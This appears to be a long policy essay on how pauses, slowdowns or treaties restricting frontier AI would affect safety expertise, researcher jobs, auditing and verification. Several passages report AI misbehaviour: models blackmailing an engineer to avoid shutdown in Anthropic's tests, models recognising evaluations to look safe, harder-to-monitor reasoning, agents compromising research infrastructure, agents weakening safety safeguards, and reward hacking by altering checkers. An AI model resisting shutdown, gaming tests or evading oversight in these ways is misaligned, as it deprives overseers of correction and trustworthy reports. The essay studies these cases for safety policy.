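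Carlsmith roughly estimates how much alignment researchers would have to achieve to justify a delay. About 0.75 per cent of the world's people die each year, and he puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at 0.1 per cent. Suppose that safe superintelligence would remove both risks. A year's delay is then worthwhile if alignment research reduces the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point in that year. The lower figure applies if what matters is the survival of civilisation, and the higher one if what matters is the lives of people now alive. Carlsmith thinks researchers could easily manage this for some years, though maybe not for decades. But that depends on them staying productive, so a restriction that drove many of them away might not be worthwhile even if it fully held back capabilities.

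Carlsmith expects that a company that drops out of the race could put more of its resources into safety, though it would fall behind the frontier. This conflicts with Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which warns that developers who pause while others carry on would lose their ability to do safety research. Each may be right about a different period. In the first months, the company would still have its models, chips and a large staff with time to spare. The policy's warning becomes more plausible later, when customers have left for better models and the company's own have become outdated.

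### Moving capability researchers into safety work

Redirection means moving capability researchers into safety work during a restriction. Safety teams are so small that even a modest transfer would greatly enlarge them. If the four companies in Olson's count had a total of 1,000 capability researchers and half of them moved to safety, the safety staff would more than double, from 373 to 873.

A contributor to an online forum discussion about pauses proposed that, during a pause, a company should be able to spend more than half its computing power on safety and move more than half its capability researchers to meaningful safety projects. As a pause comes closer, the company should raise safety research above 10 per cent of its work and plan for the change every day, because a jump from 2 per cent to 50 would waste much of the effort in the confusion. Another contributor suggested that a company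 might have to dismiss three quarters of its staff and run existing models for customers. That might keep the company in business, but it would lose many of the people whom the first contributor wanted to move to safety work.

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, proposes in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) that the government first specify which kinds of automated AI research would pose severe risks, and at what level. If a company crossed that threshold, the government would give it incentives to move talent and computing power out of that research. Those resources could go into safety, which here includes making models safer and helping society withstand what models can do, or into wider use of existing AI, such as serving more customers or building scientific tools like AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for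 predicting the shapes of proteins.

The plan would probably preserve more general AI skill than safety expertise. An engineer who moves from training frontier models to building tools for biologists keeps up their engineering skills but learns little about alignment. If companies were free to choose, they would presumably move most people to the work that brings in revenue. Fist and colleagues leave open whether the government should try to influence that choice. The revenue could, however, ease the shortage of money that critics of a pause expect. The Institute for Progress wants the government's testing centre to draw up guidelines for reallocating researchers and chips while keeping the companies commercially viable, but it is not yet asking anyone to carry out such a reallocation.

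### Whether redirected staff would do useful work

Capability researchers already have much of the engineering skill that safety work requires, since alignment researchers also train models and run experiments, and company staff know the newest models better than anyone outside. They lack the tacit knowledge of safety research, which they would have to learn from existing safety staff. In the example of 500 people joining 373, there would be more than one newcomer for each existing staff member. Teaching takes time away from research, so a three-month pause could easily end before the newcomers had contributed enough to make up for the lost time. A two-year pause would give them a much better chance of doing so.

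Frontier companies may also lack interest in doing safety research during a pause. One critic in the forum discussion argued that they would be among the worst places to do it, because their staff are used to building ever larger models, are attached to the idea of very powerful AI, and stand to become rich if development resumes. The critic would rather see people leave for organisations better suited to the problem. Others replied that a company could prepare for a pause from the start, and that researchers who had joined it because of the danger would want to work on reducing it.

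It is hard to tell how many such people there are. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited joined because of some responsible practice it was known for. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, pointed out that candidates who need to seem a good cultural fit have a reason to cite such practices whether or not they care about them. Even sincere recruits chose a company that also offered frontier research and high pay, and a pause would show how many of them would stay for the responsible practices alone.

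A harder problem is that people could continue capability work by calling it safety research. Research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product, and a company that wants the pause to end has a strong incentive to overstate how much its work contributes to safety. One answer is the publication rule in the AI Futures Project's second option. Another is to have evaluators inside the company, who can see what an experiment is for because they attend the meetings.

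Capability work can also continue openly. Anthropic's six-week training delay does not stop its other research, and in Lifland's model it postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The company's 14-day wait on new models would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period in which AI takes over that research. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared Anthropic's offer to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Under measures this mild, hardly any capability researchers would have time to spare for safety.

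Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that Anthropic has also stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security can keep up. This gives the company's safety staff more time with each model before the public gets it. But researchers at universities and small non-profits, who depend on released models, get nothing new to study, so the measure could widen the gap in expertise between insiders and everyone else.

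Finally, companies might manage redirected staff badly. A contributor to a related discussion guessed that good management could make safety research during a pause more than ten times as fast as bad management, and preferred one year under an excellent safety researcher to three under the average head of an AI company. They reasoned that AI systems would do most of the work, so progress would depend on managers who could judge which models to trust and how to read ambiguous results. No data supports the factor of ten. Still, a company that moved 500 researchers into safety would need perhaps 50 people to lead them, and few safety researchers have led a large team. Capabilities managers have that experience, but they would be choosing projects in a field they barely know.

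### Jobs that rules create

Rules can create demand for experts directly. If the law requires a company to show that a model is safe, the company has to employ people who can produce the evidence, and somebody else has to employ people who can check it. Carlsmith would ban risky development until a neutral third party had certified the company's safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. He wants these cases to be at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight, which would require far more detail than AI companies have to provide today.

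The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the voluntary pact of September 2026, is a small early example. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), the White House said on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by the end of January 2027. If each company needed twenty people for its team and ten auditors, the six would need 180 people, nearly six times METR's staff on the 2025 list. Some already have such teams, but SpaceX, which owns xAI, would have to start almost from nothing if Olson's count of two or three safety staff there is right.

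Training an AI auditor takes more than four weeks, so at first the companies will have to hire experts from each other, from non-profits and from government, or give existing employees new titles. The field grows only if the jobs last long enough for newcomers to train for them, and a voluntary agreement does little to guarantee that. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf objected that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. The objection also applies to careers, since a company that can dismiss its evaluators at will gives them little reason to specialise.

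The arrangement is spreading, however. In a statement quoted in Manton Reece's blog post *Pacing the Frontier*, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. Lifland disagrees with Amodei about much else but supports the parts of Amodei's proposed law that would make such evaluators compulsory and require testing by government agencies or organisations they license.

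The American government would need more experts. Fist and colleagues want Congress to give the testing centre at least $84 million a year, about eight times its present funding. The same institute had earlier recommended a staff of 184, compared with perhaps ten on the 2025 list. Some of the staff would work inside the companies, giving government evaluators the familiarity with training methods that the British institute's staff reportedly lack. The centre could also pay for computing power for the companies' alignment teams, partly protecting their experiments if a company ran short of money.

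Most of this demand depends on new models. Amodei's proposed law would require a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using one internally. A slowdown with strict checks would therefore keep evaluators busy, while a complete halt would leave them with few new models to assess. A halt would instead create work in verification, which means checking how others use their chips, for example by measuring a data centre's power consumption or rerunning a sample of its computations. The Institute for Progress counts barely 50 people in the world who work on the technical side of verification, and it proposes prize competitions to attract more. A treaty could multiply that number many times, but the new recruits would mostly be experts in hardware and security, and the work would not teach them how to align a model.

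An international agreement would also need assessors whom rival governments trust. Assessors judging an American safety case might have to see the developer's most valuable secrets, and Carlsmith expects the United States to assume that any Chinese assessor would pass them on. China would presumably suspect American assessors of the same. The two countries could therefore each have plenty of competent assessors but almost none whom both would accept.

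A restriction with a clear condition for ending it could create more demand for safety expertise than any auditing rule. If companies may not build the next model until they can show that it is safe, solving the safety problem becomes the way to make money. One participant in the forum discussion predicted that a multi-year pause would draw in an enormous number of people for this reason. Another doubted that a pause would last that long, and asked how outsiders could get the latest models for safety research without also using them to improve capabilities. The incentive also depends on the test, because if a persuasive report is enough to pass, companies will hire people who can write one. A contributor to the 2023 debate feared that public pressure might similarly lead companies to replace their safety teams with compliance and public relations staff.

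### Pausing later, when a test demands it

The same contributor favoured a conditional pause, which resembles the "surgical pause" but is timed by standard tests. Development continues until a model reaches a set level of risk, then stops until the developer can show that the danger will not arise. The trigger might be a model that can do 80 per cent of the steps needed to copy itself and survive on its own, with 80 per cent reliability. The alternative in 2023 was an unconditional pause, such as a ban on anything more powerful than GPT-4.

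Waiting to pause would give researchers stronger models to study. It might also make the pause last longer, because clearer evidence of danger would make governments and the public more willing to accept it. Development would stop and restart based on evaluators' results, so their skills would matter far more than under a fixed ban, which requires only counting arithmetic operations.

That gives evaluators a heavy responsibility, because a model that detects a test and underperforms could cross the threshold unnoticed. Setting the trigger well below the dangerous level leaves a margin for error but starts the pause earlier, which gives up some of the advantage of waiting. Lifland thinks contested judgement calls are unavoidable given the present state of risk assessment, and wants AI companies to pause capability research as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate an international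 slowdown.

The argument for delaying a restriction was stronger in 2023 than it is now. Researchers could then expect the next few generations of models to show kinds of misbehaviour they had never been able to study. If Amodei is right, they already have more misbehaviour to study than they can examine, so another generation would teach them less and leave less time before models become dangerous.

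Carlsmith would set conditions at every new level of capability rather than choose one moment to stop. Developers would have a realistic way to meet the conditions each time, and he would adjust the standards if unapproved projects elsewhere were catching up. Alignment researchers would then get a stronger model after each stop, and evaluators would have steady work. The stops would have to be long enough for researchers to finish their work on the previous model, and 14 days would rarely be enough.

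## The case for letting some AI expertise lapse

Someone who wants a ban to last for decades may see part of the loss of safety expertise as a benefit, because much of what an alignment researcher knows is also what a developer needs to build a stronger model. A ban meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence is more secure when few people still know how to train a frontier model. Keeping that number low would mean letting the skills of some safety staff lapse too.

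### Disarmament that is hard to reverse

The most developed version of this idea concerns nuclear weapons. In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, Ritchie (2023) asks how a country could disarm so thoroughly that it would struggle to rearm. He treats a nuclear weapons programme as a system with four kinds of parts: materials such as factories and plutonium, the skills of the people who work with them, the institutions that direct those people, and shared beliefs about what the weapons are for. Somebody has to fund the sites, train recruits and keep politicians interested, and when they stop, the system begins to break down.

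A country that scraps its warheads but keeps the factories and staff can make new ones fairly easily. Ritchie calls this weak decline. In strong decline, the factories have closed, the experts have retired or died, and few people still believe in the weapons, so the country would have to reinvent them. Ritchie calls such weapons "uninvented", an idea he takes from the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi. Written knowledge can survive even then. MacKenzie's example was a world without car factories, petrol or roads, where nobody alive had ever driven but libraries still had books on motor mechanics.

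In Ritchie's account, the United States began losing its nuclear weapons expertise in the 1990s without meaning to. Senior officials lost interest in nuclear weapons because the Soviet Union had collapsed, a nuclear career became less attractive to military officers, and the weapons laboratories had trouble filling senior posts. The closure of the Rocky Flats plant ended production of one type of warhead, and it was estimated at the time that moving the plant's work elsewhere would take at least 12 years. The government had to intervene to stop the decline, but a government that wanted to disarm could have let it continue.

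Ritchie doesn't think anyone can guarantee that disarmament will last. A determined state could probably rebuild its weapons, and a simple fission bomb would be much easier to reinvent than a compact thermonuclear warhead. A civil nuclear industry would also preserve some of the relevant skills. He acknowledges that the argument is partly speculation, because no established nuclear power has ever disarmed.

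### Skills that serve both purposes

Suppose a model has learned to cheat on programming tasks by altering the program that checks its answers. To stop this, an alignment researcher has to repeat part of the training with a checker that the model can't fool. The researcher needs to know how to set up the tasks, run the training on thousands of chips and notice when it is going wrong, and a capability researcher needs the same skills. The retrained model may well be more capable as well as safer, because it has to learn to program once it can no longer score points by cheating.

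A workforce kept for safety research could therefore return to capability research. If 500 capability researchers spent a two-year pause on safety, they would keep much of their old skill and could resume capability work the day the pause ended, which their company would welcome. But under a treaty meant to last for decades, each country would have a trained team ready to break the treaty, and its rivals would know about that team.

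Carlsmith notes that someone who is worried enough that alignment research will produce capability breakthroughs, or pessimistic enough about its chances of success, can argue that nobody should do it even during a ban. He attributes a position close to this to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think people are not currently intelligent enough to solve alignment, and should first find ways to enhance human intelligence and then leave the problem to their smarter successors. If they are right, the world could lose today's alignment researchers without losing much chance of a solution.

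Even the leading advocates of a ban don't want all safety research to stop. Carlsmith notes that Yudkowsky has supported interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings. When the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) changed its strategy in 2023 to press for an international halt, it kept some technical alignment research, though it grew more pessimistic that the work would succeed in time.

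### What the draft treaty would forbid

In their draft treaty for MIRI, Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but they think a limit on computing power would not last without such restrictions. If better algorithms kept cutting the computing power required by a factor of three each year, as in the past, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today, the treaty's legal limit, would take about 10²² in a little over four years. A developer with sixteen H100 chips, the most that anyone could keep outside a monitored facility, could then train that model in about a week instead of two years, without inspectors seeing it.

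Progress could also come suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing power required about sevenfold, equivalent to roughly two years' progress at once. Inspectors might have little warning of another such discovery. A method unlike current machine learning might need so few chips that monitoring chips would achieve very little.

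The treaty would therefore restrict research on better ways to train general-purpose models, on training them across many small sites, and on designing or manufacturing better AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal. An international body would classify restricted research as either prohibited or allowed under monitoring, and governments would have to stop people from funding, publishing or teaching prohibited research. A professor could presumably still teach how companies trained the models of 2025, because the restrictions are aimed at improvements. But students would have no frontier training runs to practise on, so they would acquire explicit knowledge without much tacit knowledge.

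The treaty would probably lead to this loss of skill, though Scher and colleagues don't present it as an aim. They estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably only hundreds are critical to frontier development. A group that small could retire within a generation. Companies training models for drug discovery or self-driving cars would preserve general machine learning skills, much as a civil nuclear industry would preserve some weapons skills. The skills most likely to disappear are those that people can learn only by working on the largest training runs.

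The treaty would also leave existing AI chips in use, which strengthens the argument for letting skills lapse. Scher and colleagues considered dismantling the chips and the factories that make them, which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, but decided against it to preserve the benefits of existing AI. A government that broke the treaty would therefore already have the hardware, and a shortage of skilled people would be one of the few things left to slow it down.

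### Researchers' jobs and permitted safety work

The draft treaty doesn't guarantee researchers a job, and Scher and colleagues recognise that it may leave experts unemployed. Governments would monitor the employment of people who had worked on restricted topics and punish anyone who broke the rules, and American and Chinese auditors could work inside former AI research organisations. Scher and colleagues also suggest incentives, citing a centre founded in 1994 to keep Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work, but the draft doesn't require any government to fund a similar centre. This is a serious gap, because unemployed experts are obvious recruits for secret projects. A country that wants skills to lapse needs to support the people who have them until they retire.

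Some safety work could continue under exemptions, which the international body could grant for activities it considered safe. An exemption could even allow training above 10²⁴ operations, but the United States and China could each veto it. The draft gives safety evaluations as an example of such an activity but doesn't mention alignment research. Retraining a model that predates the treaty would have a lower limit, 10²³ operations, and anything above 10²² could use only approved techniques. An alignment researcher with a new way to correct a model could try it freely in small experiments, but would need the body's approval to test it in larger ones.

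Scher and colleagues do want alignment research. In their illustrative timetable, the world turns its resources to alignment and other problems after the restrictions have taken effect. The timetable doesn't specify who would employ the researchers in the meantime.

### Objections

Inspectors verifying a ban would need some of the knowledge that the ban would let lapse. An inspector who had never trained a large model could read the code for a training run and spot an unfamiliar technique, but might not know whether it was a harmless adjustment or a breakthrough. Researchers are still working out how to verify a research ban, and MIRI published a technical report on the methods in June 2026. There might be only a few hundred inspectors, but most of them would need replacing over thirty years, and their successors would need some way to practise.

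People would also still need to secure existing models. Scher and colleagues estimate that by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models using more than 10²⁴ operations. Many have public weights, which no government can recall. An old model can also become more dangerous without retraining if someone discovers a better way to prompt it, so evaluators and red-teamers would have work for as long as people used these models. Ritchie similarly points out that someone has to look after nuclear waste long after the reactors have closed.

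The comparison with nuclear weapons is weaker here, because a thief who copies a model's weights gets a working system without knowing how to train one. Unlike a warhead, a model that can do AI research could also help people build new ones after the human experts have retired. Scher and colleagues wrote that the models of August 2025 didn't obviously seem capable enough to advance AI research substantially. A year later, the frontier companies believed they could be close to automating it. If they were right, letting human skills lapse would achieve little unless governments also controlled what people did with existing models. Scher and colleagues expect such control to require more invasive monitoring.

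The most serious objection is that the ban might fail. Carlsmith doubts that one could last for decades. If a ban collapsed after ten years, companies would have a strong commercial reason to rebuild their capability teams first. Safety teams would probably recover more slowly, since technical safety research took about three years to double in size even during a boom.

Supporters of letting skills lapse can reply that the people who train frontier models would have lost their skills too. A country that abandoned the treaty would need time to relearn how, and others could use that time to respond. This reply is good if the main danger is cheating but poor if the treaty ends by agreement, because everyone would then want experienced alignment researchers at once.

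Enhancing human intelligence would not remove the need for them either. Carlsmith expects any method that relies on improving biological brains to take more than a decade, and he thinks the enhanced researchers would probably still have to work on real AI systems eventually. They could read today's papers, but there might be nobody left to teach them how to do the work.

### Whether safety knowledge can be kept apart

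A ban could avoid some of these problems if it preserved safety skills and let only the skills for building AI lapse. How well that would work depends on the kind of safety research.

| Kind of work | How it could help a developer | Could it survive without building skills? |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Very little. Guarding a model's weights doesn't make the model more capable | Yes |
| Evaluation | Somewhat. Tests reveal a model's weaknesses, and a developer can turn an automatically scored test into a training exercise | Mostly, because evaluators can work on finished models |
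| Interpretability | It varies. Learning why a model fails can suggest how to train a better one | Partly, because researchers can study existing models |
| Training methods for alignment | A great deal. The researcher uses the same tools as a capability researcher, and a better-behaved model is often more useful | Hardly |

Individual projects will not always fit this order, but Scher and colleagues draw a similar line, restricting training methods and possibly exempting safety evaluations. Evaluators can apparently work without knowledge of training, since researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute test the top models, reportedly without being told how companies train them. Lacking that knowledge makes it harder for the institute to help align frontier models, if it wants to, but would be useful if a treaty needs evaluators who could not easily build such models.

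If a ban preserved the first three kinds of work but not the fourth, there would still be people who could recognise a dangerous model, and perhaps explain it, but they could not correct it. That may be enough if the ban is permanent. If it is meant to end once researchers have solved alignment, they will also need the fourth kind of work, so the ban must leave room for some people who know how to build models.

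### What the three views disagree about

Belrose and Amodei disagree about how much safety researchers can learn without new models. The case for letting skills lapse depends more on whether inspectors and security staff can do their jobs with old models.

Critics of a restriction fear that skills would fade quickly once building stops. Those who want a permanent ban hope that the skills needed to build frontier AI would fade quickly, so the two sides could agree on how fast skills fade and still disagree about whether that is good. Supporters of a temporary pause need safety skills to last until the pause ends.

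During a slowdown or moratorium, people working on frontier AI might join a rival, move abroad, take up safety research or leave AI altogether. A capability researcher who became a teacher would be a loss to a company planning to resume development, but no problem for a permanent ban. One who joined a secret project would be a problem for both the company and the ban.

Governments can choose which skills to keep if they can pay people to stay and give them useful work to practise on. Otherwise, a government that wants a long ban will have to accept losing some of the people who could make it safe to lift the ban.

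## How far safety work depends on the newest models

Belrose expected safety researchers to learn little once the supply of stronger models stopped, while Amodei thinks current models could keep them busy for a long time. Experiments can test part of this disagreement by checking whether methods that work on one generation of models still work on the next. If they do, researchers who spend a two-year pause on old models will have useful skills when it ends; otherwise, their expertise will be in obsolete systems.

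This matters most when a restriction ends, or when it covers only some countries and foreign companies keep improving their models.

### Aligning

In 2025 Anthropic published tests that put models in fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI agent reads company emails and learns that an engineer who is having an affair is about to shut it down. Some models threatened to reveal the affair unless the engineer cancelled the shutdown. Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96 per cent of the time, according to Anthropic's summary of its later research, *Teaching Claude why*.

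In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for training that would stop this behaviour. They used two older models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, whose initial training predated the publication of the blackmail scenario and so could not have included it. They trained Sonnet 4 further on various sets of text, then measured how often it misbehaved, averaging over three tests that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The sizes below are in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

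| Further training | Size | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its ethics | 30 million | 3% |
| More examples of that kind | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma themselves | 3 million | 1% |

Training a model to copy good behaviour helped only a little, but teaching it the reasons for that behaviour helped a lot. In the most efficient training set, the user faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice, which made the set very different from the tests. It also produced the best overall result in a broader audit of misbehaviour. In a separate experiment, training a model on documents about Anthropic's constitution (its statement of how Claude should behave) and on stories about admirable AIs reduced the rate of blackmail from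 65 to 19 per cent.

Anthropic has applied these techniques to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5 and has seen improvements. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has also scored zero on the blackmail test. This is decent evidence that alignment methods can keep working on models newer than the ones they were developed on, but it is weaker than it looks from the perfect scores. Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on situations much like the test. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone, yet it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. Anthropic also improved other parts of its training at the same time, so the later models' results can't be attributed to these techniques alone. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they have no systematic evidence on how well the methods will work on more capable models.

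Their research also describes an older method that stopped working. When Anthropic trained the Claude 4 models, nearly all the safety training used ordinary chats. That had been enough for models that mostly chatted, but not for newer ones that could act as agents, sending emails and using other tools. Kutasov and colleagues think this gap was largely responsible for the blackmail. A researcher who had only worked with chatbots could hardly have found it. Part of the fix was surprisingly simple. The researchers added descriptions of tools to the existing training chats, and the model improved faster on the tests, even though the tools were no use for the tasks. Most of what the researchers already knew helped them fix the problem.

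Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, is less optimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Lindsey wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Poor generalisation can also become a problem from one generation of models to the next, because companies keep giving newer models new kinds of work.

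In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether a remedy developed on one model also works on others. They built automated researchers from Claude Opus 4.8 and assigned each a single kind of misbehaviour to correct. The ten kinds included deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). Each automated researcher searched the literature, proposed a training method and used it to train a model for about half an hour on a single Nvidia H200 chip. It then checked the result against public benchmarks and tried to improve it. The best methods also worked on a benchmark not used to develop them, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

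Half an hour on one chip uses thousands of times less computing power than the draft treaty's limit for unrestricted training. Researchers could therefore continue this kind of work under nearly all the proposals, though not at a company that had to use every chip to serve customers. Anthropic got similar results by training open-weight models such as Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 32B on documents about values, so people outside the frontier companies could practise these techniques too.

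However, newer models can differ from older ones in more than size. Two models from the same period probably have similar training and weaknesses, whereas a model from the following year may behave well on a benchmark only because it recognises the test. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic similarly judged most current models to be "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about later ones.

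### Evaluating

Evaluation methods seem to go out of date faster. When Anthropic examined Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, existing tests showed no misalignment because the model recognised that it was being tested. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, describes how Lindsey's team used steering, which means altering a model's internal activity while it runs, to make Sonnet 4.5 less aware of being tested. The rate of misbehaviour rose from zero to about 8 per cent.

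Evaluators who had not seen a model do this before might well have accepted the zero and approved the model. This is the worst way for a skill to go out of date, because a test that doesn't work gives the same result as a working test of a safe model. Alignment researchers whose method has stopped working may at least see the model misbehave.

To correct the result, the evaluators needed a reason to doubt the zero and access to the model's internals, but not a sophisticated new technique. Neel Nanda, whose team at Google DeepMind wrote the post, pointed out in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that simple steering had worked better than more complex methods (Nanda, 2025). Ordinary customers can't access a proprietary model's internals, so a pause that gave outside evaluators only customer access would leave them with the tests that had failed.

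Evaluators also read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, but this too is becoming less reliable. Lindsey reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey therefore wants to develop ways to monitor a model's internal activity directly.

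A halt now would give researchers time to develop such monitoring and test it on Mythos 5.2 and Astra. If a halt had begun in early 2025, they would have had neither model, and much less reason to worry about silent reasoning. Belrose's argument is therefore stronger for evaluation than for alignment. A halt today would not necessarily be a mistake, though, because evaluators have not yet dealt with the problems they already know about.

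Lindsey's own team has little time for long-term research. It used to work mainly towards a full understanding of how neural networks operate, but over the past year it has moved towards research that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is the growing demand for investigations of real incidents, in which models have attacked other people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. A slowdown that reduced such incidents might let the team return to some of its longer-term work.

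### Securing

Security staff can do a good deal without the newest model. They can guard the building, limit who may copy the weights and cut a training environment off from the internet. But they can't be sure that those limits will contain a model they have never tested.

OpenAI's experience in the summer of 2026 suggests that some safety work can be done without the newest models and some cannot. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, describes how on 20 July the company temporarily shut down the service that runs its training environments, because agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It later restored the service with much tighter restrictions. Until 6 August, most of the computing power for reinforcement learning experiments on Astra-class models went to runs meant to test improvements in safety and security. Engineers could have designed many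 of those improvements without Astra, but they tested them on Astra-class models. On 7 August the company found preliminary evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, which tests on an older model could not have revealed, and moved it to environments with still higher security.

A worldwide pause would do much less harm to security skills than a national one, because attackers and defenders would both be limited to existing models. If only the United States paused, people trying to steal an American company's weights might be able to use newer foreign models while its defenders practised against old ones.

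The same goes for evaluation, but evaluators have more to catch up on when development resumes, because their tests can stop working on new models without anyone noticing.

### How much of the research AI can already do

If AI systems soon do most safety research themselves, it will matter less whether people keep their skills. In a second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimated how often coding agents completed its researchers' tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved watching a training run for problems, but only 25 per cent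 of those that involved writing code to run and serve models.

Researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so the rise may not come only from better models. The agents also still needed a lot of supervision on longer tasks. OpenAI wrote in its September report that people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) quoted the company as saying in November that "humans are still central to AI development".

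*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured something closer to scientific judgement, using eight open-ended problems that Jaffe and Sherburn wrote to be typical of frontier AI research. The tested model designed experiments and drew conclusions from the results, while a separate coding agent carried the experiments out. Every model worked with the same coding agent, so none could do well just by being a good programmer. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, and took the best human attempt as the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as that standard, and this kind of efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

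If the result holds for safety research, a safety team could learn as much from 25,000 chips with Opus 5.5 choosing the experiments as from 57,500 chips with human experts choosing them. That would be especially valuable during a restriction that rations chips. But Jaffe and Sherburn gave every participant the problem and a way to score the answer, so they did not measure whether a model can choose a problem worth solving, which they regard as another part of research judgement.

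### Judging whether safety work is sound

In safety research, it is often unclear whether a better score means a safer model. Suppose an AI agent reports that a new training method has reduced deception on a benchmark from 20 per cent to 1 per cent. The model may have become more honest, or it may have learned to recognise the benchmark, as Sonnet 4.5 recognised its tests. An agent rewarded for lowering the score gets its reward in either case. Somebody has to think of the second explanation, design an experiment to rule it out, and then decide whether the evidence is good enough to release the model.

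Chen and colleagues gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours to devise methods for the same benchmarks, where the score is reasonably trustworthy. The best automated methods beat theirs, and starting the automated researchers off with human ideas did not improve the results. Human experts may therefore soon add little to work on misbehaviour that people already understand well enough to measure. But people had to discover that misbehaviour and build the benchmarks first. Chen and colleagues deliberately chose problems with objective measures, and they cite an argument that automated researchers could be dangerous on problems without such measures, because human supervisors might not notice their mistakes.

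*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI can judge research that has no such measure. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety experiments, and experienced researchers in groups of four scored them separately, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The test used 92 pairs of proposals in which the researchers felt confident and the scores were well apart. Various models were asked which proposal in each pair was better. Claude Fable 5, the best of them, agreed with the researchers on 60 per cent of the pairs, while other researchers agreed with them on an estimated 77 per cent. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both very good at general agent tasks, did about as well as chance.

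With only 92 pairs, each model's score could be off by about ten percentage points. Fable 5 reached 69 per cent on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. In the online discussion of *TASTE*, a reader also objected that the humans could discuss their opinions and the models could not. One of the benchmark's creators conceded this, but thought it fairer to let a model reason for longer than to have it hold discussions. The objection matters because the researchers agreed with one another only 53 per cent of the time before their discussions, hardly better than chance. They reached 68 per cent after discussion, counting only the scores they felt sure about.

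Human experts judge safety research better than current models do, but much of their judgement comes from arguing with one another. If a restriction scattered a team of ten across ten employers, all ten would still be in the field, but they might judge research noticeably worse.

AI reviewers may also share the faults they are looking for, a problem human reviewers mostly don't have. EconoTimes reported that two of OpenAI's internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. A company that let such agents decide whether its safeguards were good enough would be taking a serious risk, however well the agents did on other research tasks.

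For the next few years, companies will probably need fewer people to run safety experiments and more who can judge them. At OpenAI, human contributions to safety and alignment, measured in workweeks, rose by 77 per cent between January and September 2026, even as the company's use of agents increased. This was the largest absolute increase in any research area it tracked. OpenAI attributed the rise to new hires, staff who moved into safety work and the aftermath of the attack on Hugging Face.

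People usually learn to judge experiments by running them and asking more experienced colleagues what went wrong. At OpenAI, several teams that held office hours to help researchers with failing experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Coding agents now answer many of those questions. This saves time, but a newcomer who asks an agent may miss a colleague's explanation of why the result looked suspicious. Companies could therefore lose some tacit knowledge to automation even without restrictions on AI.

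### If a restriction also limited the use of AI in research

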